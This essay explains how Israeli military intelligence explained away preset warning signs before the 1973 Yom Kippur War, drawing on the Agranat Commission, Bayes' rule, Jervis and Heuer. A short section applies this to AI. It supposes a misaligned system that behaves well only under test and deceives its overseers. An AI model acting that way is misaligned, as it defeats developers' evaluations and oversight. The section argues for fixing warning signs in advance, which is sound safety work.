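# Why warning indicators fixed in advance are explained away: the 1973 Yom Kippur War, its critics and the case of AI

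## Warning indicators and how evidence should change a belief

A warning indicator is a type of event, named in advance, that observers would expect to see if a feared development were under way. Intelligence services have written lists of such events since the late 1940s, chiefly to detect preparations for a military attack. They write them in quiet times so that analysts will recognise the signs when they come. But before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, starting the Yom Kippur War, Israeli military intelligence recorded many such signs and interpreted them to fit its existing assumption that Egypt would not yet fight. Scholars still dispute how that happened, and the dispute now also matters for artificial intelligence, whose developers write their own indicators for systems that might become dangerous.

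Strategic warning is notice that an enemy is preparing an attack, given early enough to act on. Tactical warning comes when the attack is already in motion. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, attribute the difference to the source of the knowledge. Detection devices give tactical warning, a few hours of it at best, whereas strategic warning has to come from people who infer the enemy's intentions from its actions. A country can have one without the other. Cynthia Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, describes how the Japanese army in Manchuria watched Soviet forces build up for about seven months in 1944 and 1945, and correctly judged that the Soviets would be ready to attack at any time after 1 August. The attack came around midnight on the night of 8 August, and the Japanese had no immediate notice of it.

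Grabo, who specialised in warning for the US government from 1949 until 1980, disliked the official American definition of strategic warning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as notification that hostilities "may be imminent". She wanted analysts to judge whether an attack was probable, and thought the date of an attack was the hardest thing to estimate. Moving divisions and stockpiling supplies can take weeks or months and is hard to hide. The last steps before an assault, such as giving final orders and issuing ammunition, leave little for an outsider to see, so evidence may become scarcer as the attack approaches. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, proposes dropping the terms "strategic warning" and "tactical warning" because officials and scholars use them in contradictory ways.

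Warning analysts also distinguish an indicator, which is a type of event on the list, from an indication, which is an actual occurrence of it. One indicator on the American list was active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface ships. A Soviet TU-95 aircraft's flight over the US carrier *Constellation* was an indication. Some indications point away from war. In *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, Grabo (1972) imagines a build-up of Soviet troops on the Chinese border with no sign of mobilisation or requisitioned transport behind it, and interprets the missing transport as a sign that nothing will probably happen soon.

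### The American indicator list

The system behind that list grew out of the early Cold War. Grabo repeats, without vouching for it, a story that President Truman asked during the 1948 Berlin blockade who was keeping track of all these indications. By early 1949 at least two American groups were doing so, and by the spring of 1950 both were alarmed. Their informal reports probably never reached policy makers. North Korea invaded the South in June, and within weeks the agencies had set up a joint committee, which became the Watch Committee in January 1951. A full-time staff, the National Indications Center, did the committee's research from 1954.

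Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators* describes the committee's weekly routine. The Center's staff of 25 and the member agencies screened reports over the weekend. The committee met for two or three hours on Wednesday morning and drafted its conclusions during the meeting, and the printed report went out on Friday. In a crisis, the same people could get a conclusion to the White House in under an hour. Their field was narrow. *Watchman for All Seasons*, an account of the committee, describes its main task as detecting preparations for an attack on the United States, its forces abroad or its allies, largely by the Soviet Union, Communist China and their partners.

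By the early 1960s the Center's revised list ran to 123 indicators in three sectors. Ramsey and Boerner print a sample, from which these items come:

| Sector | Number of indicators | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental strike forces | 28 | Tankers and long-range bombers deploy in strength to forward bases |
| General military activity | 62 | Combat units receive specially controlled weapons; new cryptographic systems appear widely |
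| Civilian activity | 33 | Factories convert from civilian to military production; Soviet scientists cancel visits abroad |

Analysts compiled indicator lists before a crisis partly because crises are rare. Grabo counted only a dozen or so in twenty years that deserved study as warning problems, and an analyst might see one or two in a career. During a crisis, the number of reports that need attention can rise tenfold, and nobody has time to research how the enemy calls up its reservists. The compilers drew on general military logic, their knowledge of the enemy's doctrine and what the same country had done last time. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 led them to refine a number of items. The lists also helped collectors know what to look for. Patton wanted one for embassy staff in Moscow, who might notice on an ordinary day that some underground stations had closed or that the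 fire engines had left their usual stations.

Grabo thought that analysts learned most from writing the list of indicators, and she had modest hopes for its use afterwards. Even a major national mobilisation might involve only a fairly small fraction of the items, and collectors would observe fewer still. She wrote that merely ticking items off "has never produced warning" and never would. One reason is that the list contained events but no estimate of how much each should change an analyst's mind.

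### How much a sign should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, supplies that missing quantity. In its odds form it reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The prior is the probability an analyst gives a hypothesis before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. This rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of an attack given a sign equals the probability of the sign given an attack, times the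 prior probability of an attack, divided by the overall probability of the sign. When this expression is divided by the same expression for "no attack", the overall probability of the sign cancels out.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a neighbouring country will attack this autumn at 5%, and then hears of large manoeuvres near the border. If the neighbour meant to attack, it would hold such manoeuvres with probability 0.9. But it trains most autumns, and would hold them with probability 0.6 even if it didn't mean to attack. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds of an attack go from 1/19 to 1.5/19, and the estimate rises to about 7%.

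Suppose the analyst instead hears that front-line companies have received maps of the territory across the border. Such a report might arrive before only half of real attacks, and in one peaceful autumn in a hundred. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, the odds become 50/19, and the estimate rises to about 72%. The figures are invented, but the example of the maps comes from Grabo, who remarked that an analyst might watch for a lifetime without getting that report in time, and wouldn't need a filing system to see that it mattered.

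Manoeuvres accompany attacks more reliably than the report about maps does, but they are nearly useless as evidence of an attack because they so often happen without one. They lack diagnosticity, the power of an indicator to separate one hypothesis from another, which the likelihood ratio measures. Ramsey and Boerner, who in 1963 had five specialists weight part of the list, explained without a formula that an indicator with much the same weight under two hypotheses gives little help in choosing between them.

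The compilers disagreed about what belonged on a list. Patton defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviets *must* take before they are ready for war, while Grabo defined it more loosely as a step the enemy "should or may take". Patton's definition makes the top half of the ratio high, but the bottom half may be high too, since a country may do before an exercise much of what it has to do before a war. Patton recognized this problem, and also wanted list-makers to ask which steps would "only, or most likely, follow their decision to initiate hostilities".

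Necessary steps are more useful as evidence when they fail to appear. If the analyst could be certain that the neighbour had held no manoeuvres, the ratio would be 0.1 ÷ 0.4, and the estimate would fall from 5% to about 1.3%. Analysts can rarely be that certain. If collectors have only a one-in-five chance of detecting manoeuvres, the absence of any report lowers the estimate only to 4.7%. The rule also limits what a list can consistently contain. American indicators included both harsher Soviet propaganda and a sudden shift to softer themes, because an enemy might want its victim to relax. Both can raise the estimate only if an unchanged tone lowers it, since otherwise the analyst would grow more worried whatever Moscow broadcast.

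Weak signs can add up. Five signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 7.6, which raises the probability of an attack from 5% to about 29%. This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether an attack was coming, seeing one sign would not make the others more likely. Military signs often aren't independent. A single big exercise produces troop movements, cancelled leave and heavy radio traffic, so an analyst who multiplies the three ratios counts the exercise three times.

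### Prevailing assumptions

In an intelligence service, the prior comes largely from a prevailing assumption, a belief about what the other side will do that the organisation uses to interpret new reports. No analyst can work without one. In Grabo's example, a report that an army is issuing new cards to its reservists may mean a call-up, routine refresher training or a change in office procedure, and a reader needs some view of what the government wants before choosing among them. Intelligence offices once hung up signs telling analysts not to reason beyond their data. Grabo was glad to see the signs go, because the data would almost always be inadequate. The assumption that nothing unusual is happening is also usually right. She estimated that things are "pretty normal" about 95% of the time, so an analyst who reported normality every day without reading anything would seldom be wrong.

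Patton wanted warning officers to deliberately adopt a more pessimistic assumption. He wanted them to suppose that the Communist states were looking for an opportune moment to attack, that the attack would aim at surprise, possibly in a period of calm, and that the enemy might decide on war without the forces Americans would think necessary. The Israeli assumption of 1973 contradicted the last of these. Patton admitted that each supposition could be challenged in a given case. His remedy replaces one assumption with another and raises the risk of false alarms, which he thought joint review by several agencies would limit.

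A strong assumption that war is unlikely lowers the prior, and with a lower prior the same evidence should lead to a lower estimate. An analyst who starts at one in a thousand instead of 5%, and then learns about the maps, ends up just under 5%. That reasoning is sound, although the starting figure may be wrong. The error comes when the assumption also changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose the analyst decides that the maps must belong to an unusually realistic exercise, only because an attack seems out of the question. The analyst now treats the maps as equally probable with or without an attack, so the ratio drops to 1 and the estimate does not move. This counts the low prior twice. The same explanation would be sound if the analyst had independent grounds for expecting such an exercise, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether the analyst had them.

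In Grabo's account of June 1950, American intelligence did not expect North Korea to attack, so analysts mistook what they detected of its final deployments for exercises. They also had less evidence to work with, because the same disbelief had led the agencies to put little effort into collecting information on North Korea. Grabo concluded that analysts will read late signs correctly only if they have already judged the likelihood of attack correctly. If she is right, late signs cannot be relied on to correct a bad judgement. She was maddened by the colleague who accepted every indication and then said, "I just do not believe he'll do that." She thought warning was partly a problem for psychologists.

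Writing indicators down in advance is a partial defence against that colleague, because it settles which events deserve attention before anyone has a reason to dismiss them. But it leaves open how probable those events would be in peacetime. Analysts working from the American list had to judge that as events unfolded, with the prevailing assumption available to guide them.

### Warning signs for AI

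Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. It can arise because developers train a modern system on examples and feedback rather than writing its aims line by line, and must then infer from its behaviour what it has learned. A system with the wrong aims might behave well whenever that served it, for instance during a test, so good behaviour under test may have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Researchers therefore try to name beforehand conduct that would be hard to explain innocently, such as deceiving the people who oversee the system, and some developers have written warning signs into published safety frameworks. Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, argue for strategic warning of new technologies in general, because once a technology is in use it may be too late to shape its applications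 or prepare for the consequences. An AI developer has a further reason to decide early what will count as a warning sign, because by the time one appears, the company may have a product to release and a rival about to release one, and will welcome an innocent explanation.

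## What Israeli intelligence assumed and saw before the 1973 war

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in June 1967. Six years later its army still held both and faced the Egyptians across the Suez Canal. Only AMAN, the army's Directorate of Military Intelligence, told the government whether Egypt and Syria would fight to get the land back. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, ran agents abroad but had no authority to contest AMAN's estimates.

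AMAN's estimates depended on a prevailing assumption, which Israelis came to call the Concept. The Agranat Commission (1974), which the government appointed to investigate the failure, summarised it as two premises. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, especially at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

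### Where the Concept came from

Uri Bar-Joseph's *A Short Journey to the Heart of the Intelligence Failure* (2023) gives the fullest account of the reasoning. Bar-Joseph, an intelligence scholar, wrote it for AMAN's research division in 1998, and the army published it 25 years later. According to the study, AMAN accepted that Egypt badly wanted Sinai back, that President Anwar Sadat saw a need for force, if only to get diplomacy moving, and that the Egyptian army could cross the canal with the ground forces it already had. But AMAN believed that Israel's air force held Egypt back, because Egypt needed five squadrons of long-range fighter-bombers to offset it and would not have them before 1975. An analyst who believed all this could learn little about Egypt's intentions from troops gathering at the canal, because the Concept already included their ability to cross.

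The belief about aircraft came from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's former president Gamal Abdel Nasser. Marwan offered his services to the Mossad in London around the end of 1969 and went on to work for Sadat. According to Riedel, in Brookings' *Enigma*, Marwan supplied the Egyptian army's complete order of battle, its plan of attack and the minutes of Nasser's meetings in the Kremlin. He reported that Sadat would not attack without Arab partners and some way to blunt Israel's air superiority. Sadat therefore wanted bombers that could reach Israeli air bases, and Soviet Scud missiles that could threaten Tel Aviv to deter Israel from bombing Cairo. Eli Zeira, AMAN's director in 1973, later called Marwan a double agent, but Riedel and most experts who have examined the evidence think Marwan was genuine.

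Bar-Joseph thinks the Concept accurately described Egyptian policy until 24 October 1972. That day, at a meeting in his house in Giza, Sadat told his senior commanders that Egypt would fight with the weapons it already had. Some of them objected, and two days later he replaced his war minister. Detailed reports of the meeting reached AMAN in January 1973. At least part of the information about Sadat's change of mind came from the same source that the Concept had been based on from the start.

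AMAN's Egyptian branch answered on 24 January that the news did not point to a decision to open fire in the coming months. It attributed such reports to wishful thinking by the Egyptian leadership, to the leadership's attempts to frighten foreign governments into pressing for a settlement, or to observers interpreting routine training as preparation for war.

Experience seemed to support AMAN's view. In November 1972 Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Zeira told Prime Minister Golda Meir on 1 December that the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the canal was "close to zero", according to minutes summarised in the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. Two days later Meir told her cabinet, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." December ended without an attack, and reports came in that Sadat had dropped the plan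 for the time being.

### An army that depended on warning

Reservists made up four-fifths of the Israeli army, and they had to leave civilian life, collect their equipment and travel to the front before they could fight. Few regular troops held the front in the meantime. By Riedel's figures, two under-strength brigades with 177 tanks faced 1,400 attacking Syrian tanks on the Golan. Some 450 soldiers held 16 small forts along the canal, with one armoured division of 290 tanks behind them. Five Egyptian infantry divisions with 1,300 tanks were on the other side.

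These numbers were enough only if the army was warned in time to call up the reserves. It counted on at least two days' notice, and in 1972 AMAN promised in writing that five or six days was much more likely. Advance notice would also give the prime minister time to decide whether to bomb first. The Agranat Commission found that the army had treated the promise as the firm foundation of its defence plans. The army had no detailed plan for regular troops alone to stop a simultaneous Egyptian and Syrian attack.

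AMAN planned to keep its promise by watching for indicators. Bar-Joseph traces this doctrine back at least to 1960, when the Egyptian army moved into Sinai without Israeli intelligence giving warning, and writes that Zeira's renewed promise of warning in April 1973 also rested on it. It is less clear whether AMAN kept a formal list like the American one. Bar-Joseph describes several Syrian moves of September 1973 as developments "defined in advance" as signs of war of the highest level, which implies that AMAN had named and ranked them. In May 1973 AMAN also sent an American intelligence agency an assessment entitled "Warning signs of war". But when Bar-Joseph sets out the signs, he cites AMAN's numbered bulletins and doesn't mention a list among them. The record therefore supports the claim that AMAN had fixed its main indicators beforehand, but leaves open whether they were in one document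 that analysts had to consult.

### The alarm of spring 1973

In mid-April 1973, two sources reported that Egypt meant to open fire, probably within a month. About two weeks later, a third source, who had good access, gave the date as 19 May or 16 June, and in the second week of May a fourth said 19 May. Some of the sources said the planners wanted a Saturday with a full moon. Riedel writes that Marwan also sent his handler the code word for imminent war that April. On 24 April, Zeira told Meir and other ministers of the warnings of war within a month, according to minutes reported by The Jerusalem Post.

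The reports described a full crossing of the canal by five infantry divisions after a 38-minute barrage, and a Syrian assault on the Golan. Israel's own observations were less consistent. Photographs from early April showed more artillery near the canal than Israel had ever counted there, and on 2 May Egypt called up reservists. But the divisions around Cairo were still in their camps on 9 May. On the Golan, the Syrians dismantled their forward emergency positions in late April, strengthened the line again a few days later, and then once more appeared relaxed.

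AMAN found a peaceful explanation for each Egyptian warning sign. It took the warlike broadcasts from Cairo as an effort to make the regime's threats credible, and the reserve call-up as training. It thought the Egyptian air force had gone on alert because press reports about newly arrived Libyan and Iraqi aircraft might provoke an Israeli attack. AMAN was more careful about Syria, where one analyst found it hard to avoid the impression that the army was preparing to fight. Considering both countries together, AMAN concluded on 11 May that Sadat would probably not resume the war.

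The army still took precautions under an alert code-named Blue-White, calling up a limited number of reservists and moving a few units forward. Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of staff, later testified that he and Zeira had disagreed about the risk in 1973. In the testimony, published by Ynetnews, Elazar said he also thought the risk was low, but higher than at any time since 1967.

May passed without an attack, so AMAN's forecast had been correct and the alert looked unnecessary. When the head of AMAN's research department reassured Meir in October, he reminded her that AMAN had been right in May.

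It is less clear why the prediction of no war in May 1973 had been right. On 20 and 22 May two good sources told Israel that the attack had only been postponed. Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, later said that he had made Sadat wait until the autumn because their armies weren't ready. Sadat called the spring tension a deception in his memoirs, but in a 1974 interview he said he had intended to attack in May and held off, partly because of a coming Soviet-American summit. The Egyptian general who planned the timing wrote that nobody had decided on war for that month. Bar-Joseph leaves the question open. If Assad was telling the truth, the delay had nothing to do with Egypt's lack of bombers, so the absence of war in May was poor evidence for the Concept.

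Egypt also left in place some of the forces and equipment it had moved forward in the spring. Riedel lists artillery units, bridging equipment and the surface-to-air missiles, whose range covered part of Sinai. Marwan reported during these months that Sadat now thought the missiles would give his army enough cover to cross the canal and advance about five miles. On 12 June the source with the best access reported that Sadat had told Assad he would attack at the end of September or the beginning of October. In late August AMAN judged it much more likely than before that a brigade of Scud missiles had reached Egypt. It did not discuss how the Scuds might affect Sadat's decision, although Marwan had listed them as one of Sadat's conditions for war.

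### The Syrian build-up and King Hussein's visit

In the last week of August, Egypt and Syria agreed to attack on 6 October. Syria's preparations became visible first. Israeli aircraft photographed the Golan front on 3, 11 and 24 September, and each set of pictures showed more guns, armour and anti-aircraft missiles. On 13 September Israeli pilots shot down 13 Syrian fighters and lost one aircraft. The battle gave AMAN a reason why Syria might be afraid, although the reinforcement had begun before it. By 24 September AMAN reported that the Syrian army was in full emergency deployment at the front. It thought the most probable cause was fear of an Israeli strike, but noted that the same deployment would make it easier for Syria to attack.

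The following evening King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse north of Tel Aviv to see Meir. He had met Sadat and Assad in Cairo two weeks earlier, and he told her that neither would put up with the existing situation much longer. He also said that, according to a very sensitive source in Syria, the Syrian army was already in "pre-jump" positions. When Meir asked about Egypt, the king replied, in Riedel's account, that he thought the two countries would cooperate. In Bar-Joseph's account, he said that Syria would not go to war alone.

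People have disputed the meaning of this conversation since Israeli newspapers revealed it in 1993. According to the first reports, Hussein had explicitly warned of the attack, but he maintained that he had known nothing of the war until it started. He gave no date, and Riedel doubts that he knew one. Still, he had denied that Syria was acting without Egypt, the possibility that made the Syrian deployment seem harmless. Zeira and his head of research, Brigadier General Arie Shalev, thought the message too vague to change their estimate, and AMAN left it out of its written reports. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan visited the Golan on 26 September and sent part of an armoured brigade to reinforce it.

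More specific reports followed. On 29 September an American intelligence agency passed on Syria's updated war plan. The next day a source whom the Mossad considered reliable said that an attack would begin on 1 October. The head of AMAN's Syrian branch, acting on his own initiative, phoned this warning through to Northern Command's intelligence officer, and the command went on alert. When nothing happened on 1 October, Shalev reprimanded the branch head.

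### The Egyptian exercise

Egypt disguised its war preparations as Tahrir 41, a large exercise for the headquarters of all its armed services, which it announced would run from 1 to 7 October. The exercise gave it a public reason to call up reservists, cancel leave and bring ammunition to the canal. On 30 September AMAN wrote that the troop movements and other preparations might look like warning signs but were connected only with the exercise. It held to this explanation for five days.

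The explanation had precedent. By the end of September, Egypt had called up reservists 23 times that year. Zeira told the Agranat Commission that Egypt had massed troops for exercises in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973. He argued that an officer who sees such a concentration for the fourth time takes it for a drill, according to Ginsburg's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

However, some observations did not fit an exercise well. Egyptian officers collected sealed top-secret orders, naval personnel painted over windows for a blackout, and soldiers received permission, or possibly instructions, not to fast during Ramadan. The exercise also produced much less radio traffic than earlier ones. As far as Bar-Joseph could establish, AMAN's publications did not mention the sealed orders or address the reduced radio traffic. They did stress that Egyptian officers had leave to go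 on pilgrimage to Mecca in mid-October, reassuring news that was part of the deception.

Finally, Egypt kept the secret by telling hardly anyone. Israeli interrogators questioned thousands of Egyptian prisoners after the war, and Riedel reports that only one of 4,000 had known on 3 October that war would start on the 6th, while 95% had learned of it on the morning of the 6th. Egypt also misled its Soviet ally, telling the Soviet liaison officer on 2 October that Israel was preparing an attack.

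In *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, Amos Gilboa, who headed AMAN's research division in the 1980s, attributes little of the surprise to deception. He points out that a real exercise has umpires, a control staff and many exercise papers, and that Israel saw none of these after 1 October. He finds no Syrian deception at all, only ordinary military secrecy, and says that Syrian brigade commanders knew of the war from 16 September. Two Egyptian commandos whom Israel captured three days before the attack even told their interrogators the date. The prisoners' answers show that Egypt hid the date from most of its own men, which reduced what low-ranking agents could report. But secrecy of this kind cannot explain how AMAN treated the warnings it did receive.

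Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov followed the Egyptian army for the intelligence staff of Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the canal. In memoranda of 1 and 3 October, he argued that the Egyptian exercise might be camouflage for a real crossing. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedaliah, accepted AMAN's estimate and did not pass the memoranda on.

### The signs of the last days

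The table lists the main signs and how AMAN or its chiefs explained them at the time, drawn mostly from the bulletins that Bar-Joseph quotes.

| Date (1973) | Sign | AMAN's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Syrian army in full emergency deployment on the Golan | Probably fear of an Israeli strike |
| 25 September | King Hussein reports Syrian troops in "pre-jump" positions | None in writing; AMAN's chiefs thought it too vague |
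| 24–30 September | Egyptian convoys move to the canal; reservists report for duty | Preparation for the exercise |
| 29 September | American agency passes on Syria's war plan | A general plan; Syria unlikely to carry it out soon |
| 2 October | A Syrian armoured brigade, a bridging battalion and bombers move forward | Mainly defensive |
| 2 October | 1,500 tons of live ammunition go to Egypt's Red Sea sector | Possibly practice for the supply system |
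| 2 October | Egyptians improve the ramps down to the canal | Part of the exercise |
| 4–5 October | Photographs show the largest Egyptian deployment ever seen at the canal | Fear that Israel would exploit the exercise and Ramadan to attack |
| 4–5 October | Soviet families leave Syria and Egypt in haste | A quarrel with the Arabs, or mistaken Soviet fears of war |

The Syrian brigade in the fifth row was the 47th, which normally protected the regime around Homs and Hama. AMAN already knew the brigade would join the 5th Division if Syria attacked. AMAN had also ranked the forward movement of bombers in advance as one of the top warning signs.

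On 3 October Shalev briefed Meir, Dayan and Elazar in place of Zeira, who was ill. Syria now had 850 tanks at the front, up from 250 six months earlier, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two in May. Shalev told them that both armies could attack from the positions they held. But he considered a joint war improbable because he judged that Egypt still thought itself unable to fight one. Meir thanked him for calming her. The full cabinet was not due to discuss the matter until Sunday 7 October.

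Late on 4 October Israeli listeners picked up the first signs that the Soviet Union was flying out its advisers' families. Sadat had told the Soviet ambassador the day before that he had decided to go to war, and Assad had now given Moscow the date. In its first bulletin on the evacuation, at 2.40 a.m. on 5 October, AMAN favoured the explanation that Syria was expelling the Soviets, as Egypt had done in 1972. It also mentioned the possibility that Moscow expected war, and stated that evidence of families leaving Egypt as well would support this. Families were leaving Egypt too, so during the day AMAN made Soviet fears of an Arab attack its main explanation, but it still considered such an attack improbable. Zeira suggested that perhaps the Russians didn't know the Arabs well.

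By then the photographs from a flight over the canal on 4 October were ready. AMAN could no longer easily attribute so large a deployment to the exercise alone, so it also cited Egyptian fear of an Israeli strike. It thought Israel's own photographic flights on the two preceding days had probably increased this fear.

### The review of 5 October

At 10 a.m. on Friday 5 October, AMAN's analysts completed a 43-paragraph review of military activity in Egypt and Syria. Most of the paragraphs listed in detail what Israel had observed on each front. Bar-Joseph believes the list contained almost all the main signs that AMAN had defined in advance as evidence of preparations for war.

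The analysts gave their judgement at the end. In paragraph 40 they conceded that the Egyptian deployment at the canal appeared to show signs of an offensive, but wrote that, as far as they could judge, Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces, so it probably did not intend to resume fighting. In paragraph 41 they attributed the Syrian measures to fear of Israel and thought Syria unlikely to act without Egypt. In paragraph 43 they raised the possibility that Moscow was expecting a joint attack, but called such an attack improbable too.

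These paragraphs followed the two premises of the Concept in order. None of the observations listed before them showed what Egypt thought about the balance of forces. The claim about Egypt's view rested on older reporting, which the source himself had since revised. The same day, Zeira told Israel's leaders that the likelihood of war was "low and even lower than low", according to remarks published by Ynetnews.

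Elazar shared the estimate but acted on his doubts. Even (2019) recounts in *45 Years since the Yom Kippur War* that he ordered the highest state of alert for the regular army and reinforced both fronts. He did not mobilise the reserves. According to Gilboa, he assumed intelligence would warn him in good time if the Arabs had decided on all-out war.

That afternoon AMAN had a message that might have changed his mind. At about 3 p.m. its interception unit picked up a telegram from the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow. Soviet sources had told the ambassador that their people were leaving Syria because the Syrians had said that Syria and Egypt intended to go to war with Israel. AMAN's researchers spent some five hours on the telephone drafting a bulletin. They questioned the ambassador's reliability and pointed to inaccuracies in his message, such as his mention of departing experts when Israel knew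 mainly of departing families. Zeira held the bulletin back at about 11 p.m., and AMAN distributed it at 6.35 the next morning. Special listening devices in Egypt, on which he relied as a safeguard, had stayed off for most of the week.

### The last warning

Marwan had meanwhile contacted the Mossad again with the code word for war. Zvi Zamir, the Mossad's director, flew to London and met him late on 5 October. According to Riedel, Marwan had no direct knowledge of the date. A friend had told him that Egypt's national airline was moving its aircraft out of Cairo, and he knew from the war plan that the attack should come within a day of that. The Egyptian war minister had ordered the airline back to normal service on the morning of 5 October to avoid giving the plan away.

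Zamir telephoned Zeira at 2.55 a.m. on Saturday 6 October, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Zamir's telegram, now in the Israel State Archives, gave the time of the attack as "the early evening". At about 4.30 a.m. Zeira notified the army that Egypt and Syria would attack on both fronts at 18.00. Soon after nine Meir approved a large mobilisation of the reserves, but she refused to let the air force strike first.

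Marwan had the hour wrong because nobody had told him it had changed. Egypt had originally planned to attack near sunset, and Syria wanted to begin at dawn. On 3 October the Egyptian war minister flew to Damascus and agreed on 14.05 as a compromise. At 13.45 AMAN's Egyptian branch issued a bulletin setting out the updated war plan. The attack began at 13.50 according to Even, and at about 14.00 according to the Agranat Commission.

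## The view that the assumption overrode the signs

In November 1973, under public pressure, the Israeli government appointed a five-member commission of inquiry headed by the chief justice, Shimon Agranat. The commission published a partial report on 1 April 1974. The Israel State Archives describe the result as a political earthquake, in which Prime Minister Meir resigned and her government fell. The commissioners held that AMAN had enough information but did not believe it because of its assumption.

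### The Agranat Commission's case

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the failure. First, AMAN's chiefs held obstinately to the Concept. Second, Zeira had promised the army that he could always warn it in time to call up the reserves, and the Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Third, AMAN received numerous warning reports in the days before the war and misread them. It interpreted the unprecedented forces facing the front lines as a defensive deployment in Syria and an exercise in Egypt.

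The promise of warning explains why AMAN's misreading of the reports did so much damage, since the army had no worked-out plan for fighting without notice. It does not explain why AMAN misread the reports.

The Commission also found that the Concept had "in practice become obsolete" before the war, and Bar-Joseph's account of Sadat's change of policy in October 1972 supports this. AMAN therefore started from an outdated prior and then counted it twice. An analyst who started from the same prior but counted it only once could still have grown more worried as October began.

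The Commission wrote that Zeira had outstanding intellectual ability and, having held the post for only a year, had inherited his department's patterns of thought. But he had adopted the Concept, helped to strengthen it and had the final say on what intelligence meant. Shalev testified that he had been flexible about the Concept, but the Commission checked his department's documents and found that his evaluations had never departed from it. It concluded that neither man could stay in his post, and it recommended ending Elazar's appointment as chief of staff. It cleared Dayan, who in its view had no duty to order more precautions than his generals advised, and praised Meir for mobilising the reserves on the last morning. The commissioners declined to judge the ministers' responsibility to parliament. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, observed that a nation taken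 by surprise often looks for scapegoats and often finds them in its intelligence service.

### Four ways to discount a sign

AMAN's adherence to the Concept took at least four forms, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Analysts most often gave a sign a harmless explanation. For example, AMAN suggested that Egypt had moved live ammunition to practise its supply system. Such explanations were possible, and some had precedent, but AMAN needed more and more of them. By 5 October it was citing an Egyptian exercise, Egyptian and Syrian fears of an Israeli strike, and a Soviet misjudgement. A single planned attack would have explained all these events. Analysts who take the signs one at a time never have to ask how likely it is that all the harmless explanations are true at once.

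Analysts can also demand more proof for the hypothesis they find unlikely, as AMAN's researchers did with the Iraqi ambassador's telegram. Checking sources was part of their job, and the telegram did contain inaccuracies. But the news of Egyptian officers' pilgrimage leave, which AMAN stressed, deserved at least as much suspicion, because an enemy planning a surprise attack has good reason to spread reassuring news. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* reports that a commander on the northern front received a warning that Syria would attack on 2 October. The Israelis could not confirm it and dismissed it. Warnings of a surprise attack are hard to confirm because the attacker tries to keep its plans secret.

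A confident service may also decide that it needs no further information. The Commission criticised Zeira's "exaggerated caution" in not taking additional measures that might have revealed more. AMAN, for example, left its listening devices in Egypt switched off. Using a secret source can expose it, and someone who already feels sure of the answer sees little reason to take that risk. The service then never gets the evidence that might have corrected its assumption, and people may take the absence of that evidence as reassurance.

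Lastly, a summary can leave out what the details show. AMAN's analysts did this in the closing paragraphs of their review of 5 October. A minister who read only those paragraphs would have learned AMAN's opinion but little of the evidence against it. The Commission found that AMAN's confidence began to waver that morning, yet the estimate in its summaries did not change.

AMAN's analysts had recorded the ammunition and the deployments, so a better record of events would not by itself have helped them. However, the Jewish Virtual Library reports that soldiers on the southern front had a secret paper listing 14 signals of an Egyptian attack, none of which was apparent before the invasion. If that is right, the army did have a fixed list, but it failed because Egypt did not produce the signs or the soldiers could not see them, rather than because an assumption overrode them. This seems to conflict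 with Bar-Joseph's view that AMAN had seen almost all its main preset signs by 5 October. Both could be true if the soldiers and AMAN had different lists, since a soldier in a canal fort sees different things from an analyst with aerial photographs.

### How expectations shape the reading of evidence

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the general account of this behaviour in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that decision-makers fit incoming information into the beliefs they already hold. He thought this could be rational, because a single report is usually ambiguous and a well-supported belief ought to outweigh it. Scientists, too, keep a successful theory when one experiment goes against it. In his view, people go wrong by settling on a belief too early and holding on to it too long.

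Jervis also suggested in a 1968 article that people absorb contradictory information into an existing belief more easily when it arrives bit by bit than all at once. AMAN received much of its evidence this way, including the successive September photographs of the Golan front.

Heuer (1999) brought the laboratory evidence to intelligence officers in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, most of which he had written as articles for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. In one experiment he describes, psychologists showed people a blurred picture of a familiar subject and gradually sharpened it. People who started with a blurrier picture needed it to become clearer than others did before they could recognise the subject, apparently because their early guesses interfered. Heuer inferred that an analyst who follows a crisis from its confused beginning may read the later evidence less well than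 a newcomer who sees it all together. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of CIA analysis, adds in the foreword that expertise does not prevent this problem and can make it worse, because experts and their readers place more confidence in an expert's mistake.

If Jervis and Heuer are right, replacing Zeira and Shalev could not remove the tendency, because their successors would have it too. But the tendency does not show whether AMAN read the evidence badly in October. AMAN's analysts presumably had the same tendency in May 1973, when they explained away similar signs and their forecast proved correct.

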